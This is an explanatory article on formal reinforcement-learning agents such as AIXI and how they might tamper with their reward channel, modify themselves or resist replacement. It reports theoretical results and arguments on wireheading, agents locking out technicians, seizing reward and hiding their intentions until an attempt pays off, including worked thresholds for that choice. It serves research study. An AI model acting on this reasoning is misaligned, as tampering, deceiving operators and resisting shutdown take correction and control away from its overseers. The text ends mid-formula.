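# Self-modification and self-replication in formal agents that can reason about their own reward channel

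## What is a formal agent, and what is its reward channel?

In the theory of artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives input from its surroundings and chooses actions in response. A formal agent is one that a theorist has specified completely, so that the specification determines its next action from everything that has happened so far. Most of these specifications come from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which each input comes with a number, the reward, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. The reward channel is the part of the input that carries this number, together with the physical process that produces it, such as a referee program, a sensor or a person with a button.

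A program on a real computer might seize the source of its reward, rewrite its own code or goals, or start other agents. Theorists usually assume that reward comes from outside the agent and that the agent cannot change itself, and neither assumption holds for such a program. We need to understand this ordinary model before we can ask which of these things an ideal agent would do, and whether doing them would free it from limits its designers set.

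### Actions, percepts and value

At each time step t, the agent takes an action, a_t, and the environment returns a percept, e_t. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. The environment specifies the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. In reinforcement learning, each percept consists of an observation and a reward, so e_t = (o_t, r_t).

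*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a chess agent that plays through a text interface. Its actions are strings such as "Knight F3". Each percept contains an observation, which describes the board, and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won.

A policy in this sense already includes learning. An agent that plays an opening badly for a hundred games and well ever after may be following a single policy throughout, because the policy takes the whole history as its input, including the bad games. Everitt and colleagues make this point about Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm. Self-modification therefore has to mean something stronger than learning, namely that one policy (or one goal) replaces another.

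To compare policies, theorists add up the rewards that each can expect. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the later ones:

V = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The value of a policy is the average of this sum over all the futures that might follow, each weighted by its probability.

Suppose an agent has a sack of grain and two time steps. It can sell the grain at the first step for a reward of 0.6 and get nothing at the second. Or it can plant the grain, get nothing at the first step, and receive a reward of 1 at the second with probability 0.8. If γ, the weight on future reward, is 0.9, selling is worth 0.6 and planting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the agent plants. If γ is 0.5 and everything else stays the same, planting is worth only 0.4, so the agent sells. The two options tie at γ = 0.75.

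If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. An agent that maximises reward and fully controls its reward channel would reach this maximum by setting its reward to 1 at every step forever.

The value of a policy also depends on the chance that the interaction ends. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. Action 1 pays a reward of 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time the agent takes it there is an even chance that the interaction stops before the payment arrives. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 has value 1, and always taking action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent does better with the smaller, safe reward. It needs no separate survival instinct to prefer action 1, because ending the interaction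 forfeits later rewards. If every reward is negative, the agent does better when the interaction stops, since a stop counts as zero. Wyeth and Hutter note earlier work on this suicidal behaviour.

### AIμ and AIXI

Two ideal agents from the work of the computer scientist Marcus Hutter recur in the literature. One of them, AIμ, already knows its true environment, which the theory labels μ, and follows the policy with the highest value in that environment. Nobody could build such an agent for a world of any significant size, but it is useful in proofs because its behavior can't be due to ignorance of its environment.

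AIXI does not know its environment. It considers every computable one, meaning every environment that some computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to these agents, gives the weight of an environment ν as 2 to the power −K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. Before any percept has arrived, AIXI's choice is then

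AIXI = the policy π that maximises Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in environment ν. An environment with a ten-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs twenty bits. As percepts come in, AIXI revises the weights by the rules of probability, and environments that predicted the wrong percepts lose ground.

No other agent has a higher expected reward under these weights, so *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats AIXI as a theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. No program can reach this limit, because none can compute AIXI's choices exactly. The limit also depends on the theorist's choice of programming language, or more exactly of universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), because that choice affects the length of the shortest program. The choice makes only a bounded difference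 to prediction, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it can completely determine how AIXI acts.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that for any computable policy, there is a reference machine that makes AIXI follow it almost regardless of how bad the policy is. On this machine, a very short program describes an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. The short program gives this environment a high prior probability, so AIXI follows the policy unless the reward it expects from doing so is already close to zero. Because it never deviates, it never gets evidence that deviating is safe. A claim that AIXI would or would not tamper with its reward is therefore incomplete without specifying its prior. AIμ does not have this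 problem because it is given the true environment.

### Reward and utility

A reward is a number the agent receives, while a utility function is a rule the agent uses to score what has happened. In the formalism of Everitt and colleagues, the utility function assigns each history a score between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of these scores. Reward maximisation is the special case in which the score equals the latest reward. Among the many other possible rules is that of a knowledge-seeking agent, which gives higher scores to histories it considered less probable and therefore seeks surprises even without any reward.

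A utility function may also refer to states of the world, such as whether the agent has in fact won at chess. The agent cannot observe such a state directly, so it has to estimate it from the history and its beliefs.

The difference shows when the agent can forge its input. Suppose the chess agent installs a program that makes the interface report a win, with a reward of 1, whatever happens on the board. A reward maximiser scores the result as 1. A utility function over histories can score it as 0, because the history includes the agent's actions and the function can penalise the forgery. A utility function over states scores it by the probability that a real win took place, which might be 0.05 for an agent that knows it has faked the report. Everitt and colleagues regard the ability to take the agent's actions into account as the main advantage of utility functions over reward. The designer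 has to make use of that ability, because an agent whose utility function depends only on observations is as easy to fool as a reward maximiser. Theorists' standard test for this is the delusion box, a device through which an agent can choose its own percepts.

Some researchers doubt that the distinction between goals and rewards is fundamental. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of a received number. If that is right, a designer loses nothing by writing every goal as a reward. Wyeth and Hutter reply that the theorems supporting such translations typically need the Markov assumption, under which the future depends only on the present state. AIXI's environments need not satisfy it. A simpler reason to keep goals and rewards apart here is that even if a goal is translated perfectly into reward,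 the reward is still a number sent through a channel that somebody or something may interfere with.

### What the ordinary model leaves out

In the model described so far, the agent affects the environment only through its actions, and the environment affects the agent only through percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist for this reason, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI's actions respond to what it perceives, but no event in the environment can overwrite its policy. AIXI is usually compared to a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons but whose brain the game cannot alter.

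*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) names the player Alexei and calls agents like him dualistic. Its other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent who lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no clearly defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a full model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, and she can reason about her own parts and change them.

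Every actual AI system is in Emmy's position. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments for learning agents, explains that the agent is a program on a computer, and the computer is part of the environment. The agent's memory and whatever generates its reward are also part of the environment. An agent can change itself without understanding any of this. Everitt and colleagues' examples of self-modification include a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

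AIXI cannot discover that it is embedded in its environment because, as Genewein and colleagues explain, it considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable. It also cannot correctly represent a world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses this problem and proposes a remedy. Theorists have built models in which the agent is part of the computation that produces the world, but much of the work on self-modification treats the agent as separate from the environment in its calculations and lets the agent act to modify itself. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, for example, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy (or utility function) that the agent will use at the next step.

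### Three acts that are easy to confuse

Discussions of tampering often run together changing the reward signal, changing oneself and making another agent. The chess agent could do any of them.

To change the reward signal, the agent might edit the referee program so that every position earns a 1, or it might leave the referee alone and feed it a false position. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), a paper on tampering by reinforcement learners, credits Everitt and co-authors with separating these two routes, one through the reward function and the other through its input. Neither route changes the agent itself, which still scores the world by the latest reward, now always 1.

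The agent changes itself by exploiting a bug that Everitt and colleagues build into their example. The text interface accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with the constant 1. The referee still sends honest rewards, but they no longer affect the agent's utility. Whether the agent benefits from this change is harder to determine than whether it benefits from forging the reward, because the answer depends on whether the old or the new utility function scores the result.

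The agent could also leave both the referee and its own code untouched and start a second chess program on another machine. It would then have to predict what the other program will do, and it would be unclear whose rewards count. Demski and Garrabrant treat building a more capable successor as a problem in its own right, because the builder must settle the successor's goals before the successor surpasses it. Building a successor can also substitute for self-modification. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) imagines a system whose designers have made it averse to altering its own code, and suggests that it might build proxy agents to run the altered computations.

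### Rats, wires and the protection of goals

Seizing the reward signal is usually called wireheading. The idea goes back to rat experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999), the first hint came from a rat with an electrode in its brain, moving freely in an open enclosure. The experimenter gave it quarter-second bursts of current, and Olds noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one. In later tests, rats that could stimulate themselves by working a lever in an operant chamber did so compulsively and neglected food. The word "wirehead" came later from science fiction and is usually credited to a 1969 novella by Larry Niven.

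*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) uses "wireheading" in AI systems to mean only manipulation of the process that measures reward. Reward hacking is a broader category that also includes leaving the measurement alone and exploiting the designers' choice to measure the wrong thing. For example, if a cleaning robot is rewarded for an absence of visible dirt, sweeping the dirt under a rug is reward hacking, while painting over its camera is wireheading.

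Omohundro used the rats to make a point about design. He observed that a chess robot will contain a register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make that register as large as possible, it has no need to play, since a short sub-program can increment the register directly. Doing so would not help a robot whose goal is to win real games. Although the register is inside the robot, incrementing it directly corrupts the measurement of wins and leaves the robot's goal unchanged.

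In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. An agent judges a proposed change by its effect on the future, and it judges that future by its current goals. An agent that loves books can foresee that it would burn them if it were given the goal of burning them. That outcome is terrible by its current goals, so it refuses the change and guards against anyone who might impose it.

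He allowed exceptions. An agent's utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the stored function is zero. The agent might be so short of memory that it gains by deleting a part of the function it never expects to use. Or it might gain by adopting a desire for revenge and letting its rivals see it, since they can be deterred by a threat the agent would really carry out.

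This argument was first stated informally, with no theorem to support the words "almost all". It also requires the agent to foresee that changing its goals will alter its later behaviour, and to score that behaviour by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues later turned both premises into explicit conditions on an agent's value function.

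## Will an agent that can control its reward signal do so?

An agent built to maximise reward has an obvious motive to take control of its reward signal. It is less obvious how confident the agent must be before it tries, whether agents with other aims would do the same, and what else the agent would do to keep control. Researchers have proved theorems about parts of these questions, but for the rest they rely on informal arguments whose assumptions other researchers dispute.

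### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formally defined the delusion box in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They split the world into an inner environment and the box. The inner environment is the world proper, and it produces an observation at each step. The box is a function, written by the agent, that turns this observation into what the agent actually sees. Each action combines a program for the box with an ordinary move in the inner environment, so the agent can act on the world and alter its own view of it in the same step. At the start, the box passes every observation through unchanged.

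Ring and Orseau considered four agents with access to such a box. All four plan as AIXI does and differ only in what they score and how they weight the future.

The reward-maximising agent programs the box to set the reward in each observation to 1, the maximum, and can leave the rest of the observation unchanged. Ring and Orseau compare this to human drug use, except that the agent can still reason and perceive the world.

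The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1, once, when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose three forged observations would meet the condition and honest work would take ten steps. If the agent assigns probability P to the existence of a box that lets it forge observations, forging is worth at least P × 1/8, and honest work is worth at most 1/1,024. The agent therefore forges its observations if P exceeds 1/128. If honest work takes only one step longer than forgery, the threshold rises to 1/2. While the agent forges, it cannot observe its real environment, because the forged observations replace the real ones.

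The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log₂(w) errors before it has learned an environment whose prior weight is w, so it makes about 1,000 errors if the true environment has a weight of 2^(−1000). But if all the environments that contain a delusion box have a combined weight of 2^(−20), about 20 errors are enough to convince the agent that it has one. It then programs the box to output something easy to predict and blinds itself in the same way.

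The knowledge-seeking agent looks for surprises because they rule out possible environments. It can learn nothing about the inner environment from an observation it forged itself, and it misses the real observation while using the forged one. It is the only one of the four agents that avoids constant use of the box.

Ring and Orseau argued this last point for a version of the agent that plans with the true probabilities but still measures its knowledge against its original prior. They expected the version that has to learn the probabilities to behave similarly. They also suggested that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, which is a much larger claim. Their argument supports the claim that such an agent won't fool itself, but it could still do nothing that anybody asked of it. Other researchers, including Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019)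 in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the assigned task and look for ways to remove the motive to tamper.

### How sure must a reward maximiser be?

Ring and Orseau derived a probability above which the reward maximiser must use the box. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward per step it expects from honest behaviour if the box exists.

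If the agent tries to use the box and the box exists, it gets 1 per step. If there is no box, the attempt might earn nothing. Trying is therefore worth at least P. If the agent behaves honestly, it gets r in a world with a box. In a world without one it gets some unknown amount, which cannot exceed 1. Honest behaviour is therefore worth at most

P·r + (1 − P)·1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent must use the box once the least it could get by trying exceeds the most it could get by behaving honestly:

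P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

The more reward the agent expects from honest work, the surer it must be that the box will work before the formula guarantees tampering. At r = 1 the threshold is 1, so tampering is never guaranteed. The agent may still tamper below the threshold, because the formula assumes the worst case for trying the box and the best case for honest work. If honest work instead yields r whether or not there is a box, and a failed attempt yields nothing, the agent uses the box as soon as P exceeds r.

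| Expected honest reward r | The agent must use the box above | If honest work pays r in every world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | P = 0.50 | P = 0 |
| 0.5 | P = 0.67 | P = 0.50 |
| 0.9 | P = 0.91 | P = 0.90 |

If a failed attempt costs nothing at all, because the agent carries on earning r while it tries, any positive probability is enough.

The derivation does not explain how the agent arrives at P. A learning agent doesn't know at first that part of its action is a program for a box. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored its environment and now considers a box as probable as the argument requires. That is a substantial assumption, since Leike and Hutter's result on priors means that AIXI might never experiment if the choice of programming language is unlucky. The inequality implies that a reward maximiser would use the box once convinced that it had one.

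Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" and support them with "arguments". They reserve "theorem" and "proof" for something stricter, although they give proofs where they can. The algebra above is sound, but the case for the prediction-seeking agent is less rigorous because it relies on an approximate count of errors.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

So far the agent runs forever whatever it does, so it risks nothing by deluding itself. Ring and Orseau next allowed the environment to read and overwrite the agent's program. The program is now stored as text in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast computer outside the environment executes it. Each action gains a third component, the program the agent proposes to run next. Each percept includes the program the environment returns, which may differ from the one the agent proposed.

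For comparison, Ring and Orseau defined a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step at which its program is still the original text, and 0 otherwise. This agent is easy to intimidate. They describe an environment that deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes action 0, then restores it. Once the agent considers this environment probable enough, it never takes action 0 again, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless.

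They then argued that the reward maximiser with a delusion box becomes identical to the survival agent. The argument needs several special conditions:

- Only two programs can ever run, the original reward maximiser and a "simpleton" that always makes the same move and sets the box to output 0.
- Forging the reward costs the agent no information, because the true output of the inner environment, including the true reward, still reaches it in another part of the observation.
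- The agent already knows its environment and plans optimally in it, over the same number of future steps as the survival agent.

The original program sets its reward to 1 while it runs, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton runs. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the original program is intact. Two agents with the same utility, knowledge and horizon choose the same actions.

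Suppose the agent has a horizon of ten steps, and after the fourth step a technician will install the simpleton with probability 1/2 unless the agent begins by locking the door. The agent can expect 4 + ½ × 6 = 7 units of reward if it leaves the door open and 10 if it locks it. The survival agent calculates the same two values and also locks the door, and neither agent's calculation includes the job that the reward was meant to encourage.

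This argument depends on the replacement program being the simpleton. If the technician instead installed a different program that also set the reward to 1 at every step, the survival agent would still lose everything and would still lock the door. The reward maximiser would lose no reward, so it would have no reason to lock the door. It protected its own program in the original case only because no other program would keep the reward coming. Ring and Orseau believe that their special case has a more general meaning and that optimal agents in the real world would behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". They may be right, but their proof covers only the special case.

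Their other agents fare differently when the environment can rewrite them. The goal-seeking agent needs real information about threats to stay intact, but it has to block that information to benefit from forged observations. It might first look for a safe state, which Ring and Orseau say it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before turning to the box. The prediction-seeking agent has the same problem, because it risks an error whenever it observes the real world. The knowledge-seeking agent also tries to stay intact, since a simpleton discovers nothing, but it does not reduce to a survival agent, because keeping its program intact is not enough to give it the surprises it seeks.

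### Death as missing probability

In Ring and Orseau's special case, the agent is worse off if it loses its program, because the simpleton sets the reward to 0. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) considers a more final event, in which percepts stop altogether.

Suppose an environment can produce three percepts at the next step, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies. No percept arrives, and a policy needs a percept before it can choose another action, so the agent never acts again. AIXI's prior has to include environments with missing probability because some programs run forever without producing their next output, and no general method can exclude them.

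They proved that every policy has the same value in such an environment as in a modified one, where the missing probability leads to a "death state" that gives a reward of 0 forever. The zero arises because a percept that never comes adds nothing to the sum of rewards, not because a designer chose it.

Two further theorems concern AIμ, the agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some available action has nonzero value, AIμ avoids any action that brings certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, AIμ takes it.

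An agent that expects a reward of 0.4 at every step, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, values staying alive at 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4. Death is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of staying alive to −6, but death is still worth 0, so the agent kills itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the subtraction would make no difference because it would lower the value of every option equally. If the designers had modelled death as a state with its own reward, they would have subtracted 1 there too, so death would be worth −10 and the agent would choose to live. Martin and colleagues conclude that the range of rewards controls the agent's drive to preserve itself.

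They suggest that designers might exploit this by giving an agent negative rewards, so that it would have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a hazard and that giving it a reasonably safe way to die would be difficult.

Control of the reward channel complicates the proposal, because an agent that sets its own reward can give itself the maximum. Whether it prefers death then depends on the sign of that maximum. Suppose that rewards range from −0.5 to 0.5 and that honest work gives a reward of −0.1 per step. A life of honest work is worth −1 and death is worth 0, so an agent without access to the channel prefers death. An agent with access can give itself 0.5 forever, which is worth 5, so it prefers to live and tamper. If rewards range from −1 to 0, receiving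 the maximum forever is worth exactly as much as death, so the agent prefers death if it would receive even one negative reward before reaching the channel. To ensure that the agent prefers death, designers would have to make every possible reward negative.

These theorems about AIμ do not apply directly to AIXI, which has to estimate its risk of death from experience and only ever observes that it has survived. Suppose the true environment has a 10 per cent risk of death at every step, and AIXI is comparing it with a safe environment that is otherwise the same. Each step that AIXI survives multiplies the odds of the risky environment against the safe one by 0.9. After 44 steps the odds have fallen to about a hundredth of their initial value, although the true risk is unchanged. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it actually follows converges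 to zero, even if the true risk does not.

AIXI does not necessarily conclude that it is immortal. If the only danger is a cliff and AIXI never jumps, surviving gives it no evidence about cliffs, so it can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Ring and Orseau expected a learning reward maximiser to end up behaving exactly like the optimal survival agent. But if the environment can permanently replace an agent's program, the original program updates its beliefs only in histories where it has not been replaced. A learner could therefore grow careless about a danger that the optimal agent would guard against.

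### How an agent might discover the channel

In their 2022 paper "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward", Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne ask whether an agent that has to learn where its reward comes from would discover that it can seize that reward. Ring and Orseau had assumed this step. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

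The thought experiment starts with a magic device whose display shows, as a number between 0 and 1, how good the world is compared with how good it could be. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. Making the device magic rules out a badly chosen measure as the cause of the outcome.

The agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. Under the distal model, the reward equals the number on the display, and under the proximal model, it equals the number in front of the camera. Both models fit the past equally well because nothing has ever come between the display and the camera. If somebody holds a sheet of paper with a different number between them, the two models predict different rewards.

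The argument then runs on six assumptions, which in paraphrase are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it weighs the benefit of learning more against the cost.
3. It has no large built-in bias in favour of the distal model and against the proximal one.
4. It can test the two models against each other cheaply.
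5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any winnable game.

Cohen supports the first assumption with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, fifty rounds of each. To do well, it has to guess in the first few rounds what produces points, test those guesses and then exploit what it has learned. He thinks many valuable tasks in the real world are like this, and that an agent good at them will also try to work out what produces its reward.

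The assumptions about rational planning, bias and cheap tests work together, and a small calculation shows how. Suppose the agent earns 0.6 per step by honest work, ignores discounting, and gives the proximal model a probability p. It can test the models by holding a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the proximal model is right, the agent gets 1 at that step and can go on getting 1 at every later step. If the distal model is right, it has wasted a step and loses 0.6. With N steps to go, the test is worthwhile when

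0.4·p·N > 0.6·(1 − p).

At p = 0.01, the agent runs the test if it has at least 149 steps left. With five steps left, it runs the test only if p is above about 0.23. If the agent considers the proximal model a billion times less likely than the distal one, it needs about 1.5 billion steps left for the test to be worth one step of work.

A bias against the proximal model can therefore protect the channel, but only from an agent whose horizon is short enough. The bias might arise because the distal model is simpler. For a chess program, Cohen thinks the distal model "I get reward when I win" is far simpler than a model with a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result, and he expects the assumption about bias to fail there. But an agent that does useful work in the world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. In AIXI,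 a proximal model that needs 20 more bits than the distal model gets about a millionth of the distal model's weight. By the formula above, the test would then be worthwhile for an agent with about 1.6 million steps ahead of it.

One of the interviewers suggested that the designers train the bias in by occasionally covering the camera and telling the agent that the resulting numbers don't count. Cohen replied that this message would also reach the agent through something physical, such as a button. The agent could adopt a slightly more complicated proximal model, in which reward is the number in front of the camera as long as nobody is pressing the button. He acknowledged that enough such complications might make the proximal model too unlikely to be worth considering, and said he would like people to investigate this.

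The assumption that experimenting sacrifices little reward also depends on the setting. A chess program with about twenty legal moves can hardly arrange an experiment on its own hardware, while an agent that can act in the world in many ways has many experiments to choose from. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards gives up a large share of them with any experiment.

If the first four assumptions hold, the agent tests the models, finds that the distal one is false, and from then on maximises the number in front of the camera. This behaviour becomes harmful to people through the last two assumptions and the fact that a maximiser keeps reducing even small risks. An agent that has secured its reward with probability 1 − 10^(−6) can still do better by raising this to 1 − 10^(−7), for instance with a defence against comets, and its objective does not penalise the energy it uses.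 People want some of the same energy to grow food. If it is possible to gain control of that energy and the agent can outplay the people who resist, they lose it.

The interviewers asked Cohen why the agent wouldn't simply edit the memory cell that holds its reward and leave the world alone. He answered that its operators would notice and switch it off, so to keep getting reward for a long time, the agent would also need to secure itself against interference. They also asked whether other advanced systems might hold it in check. Cohen doubts it, because a guard that also maximises reward would accept an offer of maximum reward forever. Two agents with directly opposed goals might cancel each other out for a while, but he considers such a balance unstable, since either could win as soon as the other made its first mistake.

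The conclusion is conditional and probabilistic, not a theorem about AIXI, and several of its premises include the word "likely" or "probably". The argument is useful because anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which premise they reject. The premise about what is achievable seems weakest as a general principle, because the absence of a theoretical obstacle is only weak evidence that a particular agent could do something. Cohen defends it by arguing that when enough kinds of action are available, some route to control probably exists and a sufficiently advanced agent would find it.

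### Tampering as the optimal policy

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning in a broader case against building powerful AI agents. It compares the agent to a grizzly bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown bear understands that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand, and it loses interest in the tricks.

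Bengio and colleagues argue that an agent that understands its own training may notice that a certain memory location received a high value with every past success. If it could write to that location itself, it would get the maximum reward at every step, even when it could not have satisfied any human request. Its operators might object, so its plan would have to include staying switched on and having a supply of electricity and spare parts. Until such a plan is workable, the agent does best to hide its intentions, so in their account the prospect of tampering later is enough to motivate both self-preservation and deception.

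A simple model makes the waiting precise. Let the agent earn r per step honestly, forever. Alternatively it can make an attempt on the channel, which costs k steps without reward and succeeds with probability q. Success pays 1 per step forever, and failure means shutdown and nothing more. The attempt is the better choice when

q·γ^k > r.

With r = 0.6, k = 10 and γ = 0.99, the agent makes its attempt only if q exceeds about 0.66. Below that, it keeps doing its job, and its behaviour gives the operators no warning. With γ = 0.9, it never makes the attempt, however good its chances, because the ten-step delay reduces the value of success to 0.35. An agent with γ = 0.99 that already earns 0.95 honestly never makes the attempt either. These figures hold only if honest work carries no risk of shutdown. If the operators might switch the agent off anyway, honest work is worth less and the attempt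 becomes more attractive.

Bengio and colleagues cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne for the proof that tampering is optimal. They call the proof's assumptions "mild", though Cohen himself expects one to fail for a chess program and another to fail for an agent with a short horizon. Bengio and colleagues also describe tampering as the uniquely correct way for an agent to generalise from its training, but past rewards alone can't establish this. As Cohen told Hear This Idea, the distal and proximal models are equally correct as long as the agent never interferes with the channel. To favour the proximal model, the agent needs the result of a test, or enough knowledge of the hardware to predict that result.

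### Which assumptions do critics deny?

The six assumptions leave implicit that the agent seeks reward, and the most basic objection is that it may not. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. An agent might collect a lot of reward during training and still not have this preference.

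Critics who take this line can accept that an advanced agent would work out where its reward comes from. They give the example of a monk who realises that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but declines them because they would change what he cares about. The monk has formed the right hypothesis about the source of reward but doesn't want to act on it. On this view, Cohen's assumption about forming hypotheses may be true, but it doesn't imply that the agent will try to control its reward.

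Cohen argues that no agent could collect reward far better than any human, across tasks it has never seen, without trying to. An agent that has to learn its goal as it acts must treat some observation as evidence about that goal. The observation might be a score or a user's thanks, but it arrives through a physical process that the agent can interfere with. His critics reply that a person who plays a video game to win also treats the score as evidence, but may have no interest in points gained by cheating. Such a player maximises only the score they would have had if they had not cheated.

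In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly according to the reward it earned, without a model of the world to plan with. AIμ, AIXI and Ring and Orseau's reward maximiser are planners that pursue reward by definition. Turner's objection therefore does not affect the results about them, but it does bear on whether training by reward would produce such an agent.

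## Would an agent rewrite its own program or its own goals?

An agent can seize its reward signal without changing its own program. If it can also edit that program, it could change how it chooses actions or what it is trying to achieve. Omohundro argued that almost every self-improving system would refuse to change its goals, because it would judge the change by its current goals. Later theorems support this claim for agents that judge changes this way and foresee how those changes would affect them. Agents with some fairly natural designs lack one of these properties and may wreck themselves, by accident or on purpose.

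### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, posed the question as an offer they called the Simpleton Gambit. Their agents resemble AIXI but can modify their own code, which the environment can read but not change. An agent can get an extremely large reward, more than it could get any other way, if it turns itself into a simpleton, a program that takes the same default action at every later step.

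Suppose that an agent with γ = 0.9 expects an average reward of 0.6 per step from ordinary work, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. If the simpleton would receive a reward of 1 at every step, the gambit is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent would lose its ability to choose, which it used only to collect reward. The LessWrong forum's reference entry *Simpleton Gambit* concludes that a utility maximiser would accept.

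According to the entry, an agent that accepted a false offer would do very badly, because it would have become a simpleton and couldn't respond to the mistake. If a false offer leaves the agent with nothing, and the offer is genuine with probability p, the expected value of accepting is 10p. The agent should accept if p is above 0.6.

Orseau and Ring used the gambit to ask whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. When the offer is genuine, it is hard to say what the detriment is, because accepting it raises the agent's utility, the only score the agent has. The designers may lose a working machine, but the agent's utility function doesn't include that loss.

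The agent's choice can change if the offer is different. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch considered a gambit in which the agent receives both a new program and a new utility function that gives the maximum score, so the simpleton scores 1 at every step even if nothing in the world improves. An agent has a reason to accept if it scores its future by the goals it will have after the change. If it uses its present goals, it refuses because it expects that the new program could no longer pursue them.

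### Changing the policy and changing the goals

Everitt and colleagues formalized these possibilities in two models. In the policy model, each action consists of a move in the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The agent's original policy chooses the first action, the policy it names chooses the second, and so on. An agent leaves itself unchanged by naming its current policy every time.

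A policy is a function from histories to actions, so if an action could contain any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself. Actions therefore contain names of policies, and a name can be the text of a program. Some policies then have no name, and the agent can't switch to them.

In the utility model, the agent chooses a move and the utility function it will have at the next step, then follows the best policy for that function. In the ordinary setting, at least, an agent that can rewrite its goals can make any change to its behaviour, because every policy is best for some utility function. For any policy, one such function gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

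Both models exaggerate the agent's power by design, letting it make essentially any modification at any time. If an agent with all these options makes no harmful change, an agent with fewer options won't either.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that a modification affects the score and the agent's predictions only through the moves that follow. They could have written a utility function that penalizes every self-modification, but this would also penalize useful ones, such as a patch that makes the program faster without changing its behavior. Exempting only the useful changes might be hard.

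The assumption about predictions means that the world responds to the agent's actions, not to its program or goals. Orseau and Ring's version of the Simpleton Gambit breaks this assumption because the environment can read the agent's program and reward the agent for being a simpleton.

### Three ways to judge a change

An agent that considers a modification has to settle whose goals will score the future and who will be choosing the actions in it. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent by how they settle these two matters. Write u for the present utility function and π for the present policy, and u′ and π′ for the ones the agent would have after the change. The value of an action is then

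- hedonistic agent: the average of u′ + γ·V(π)
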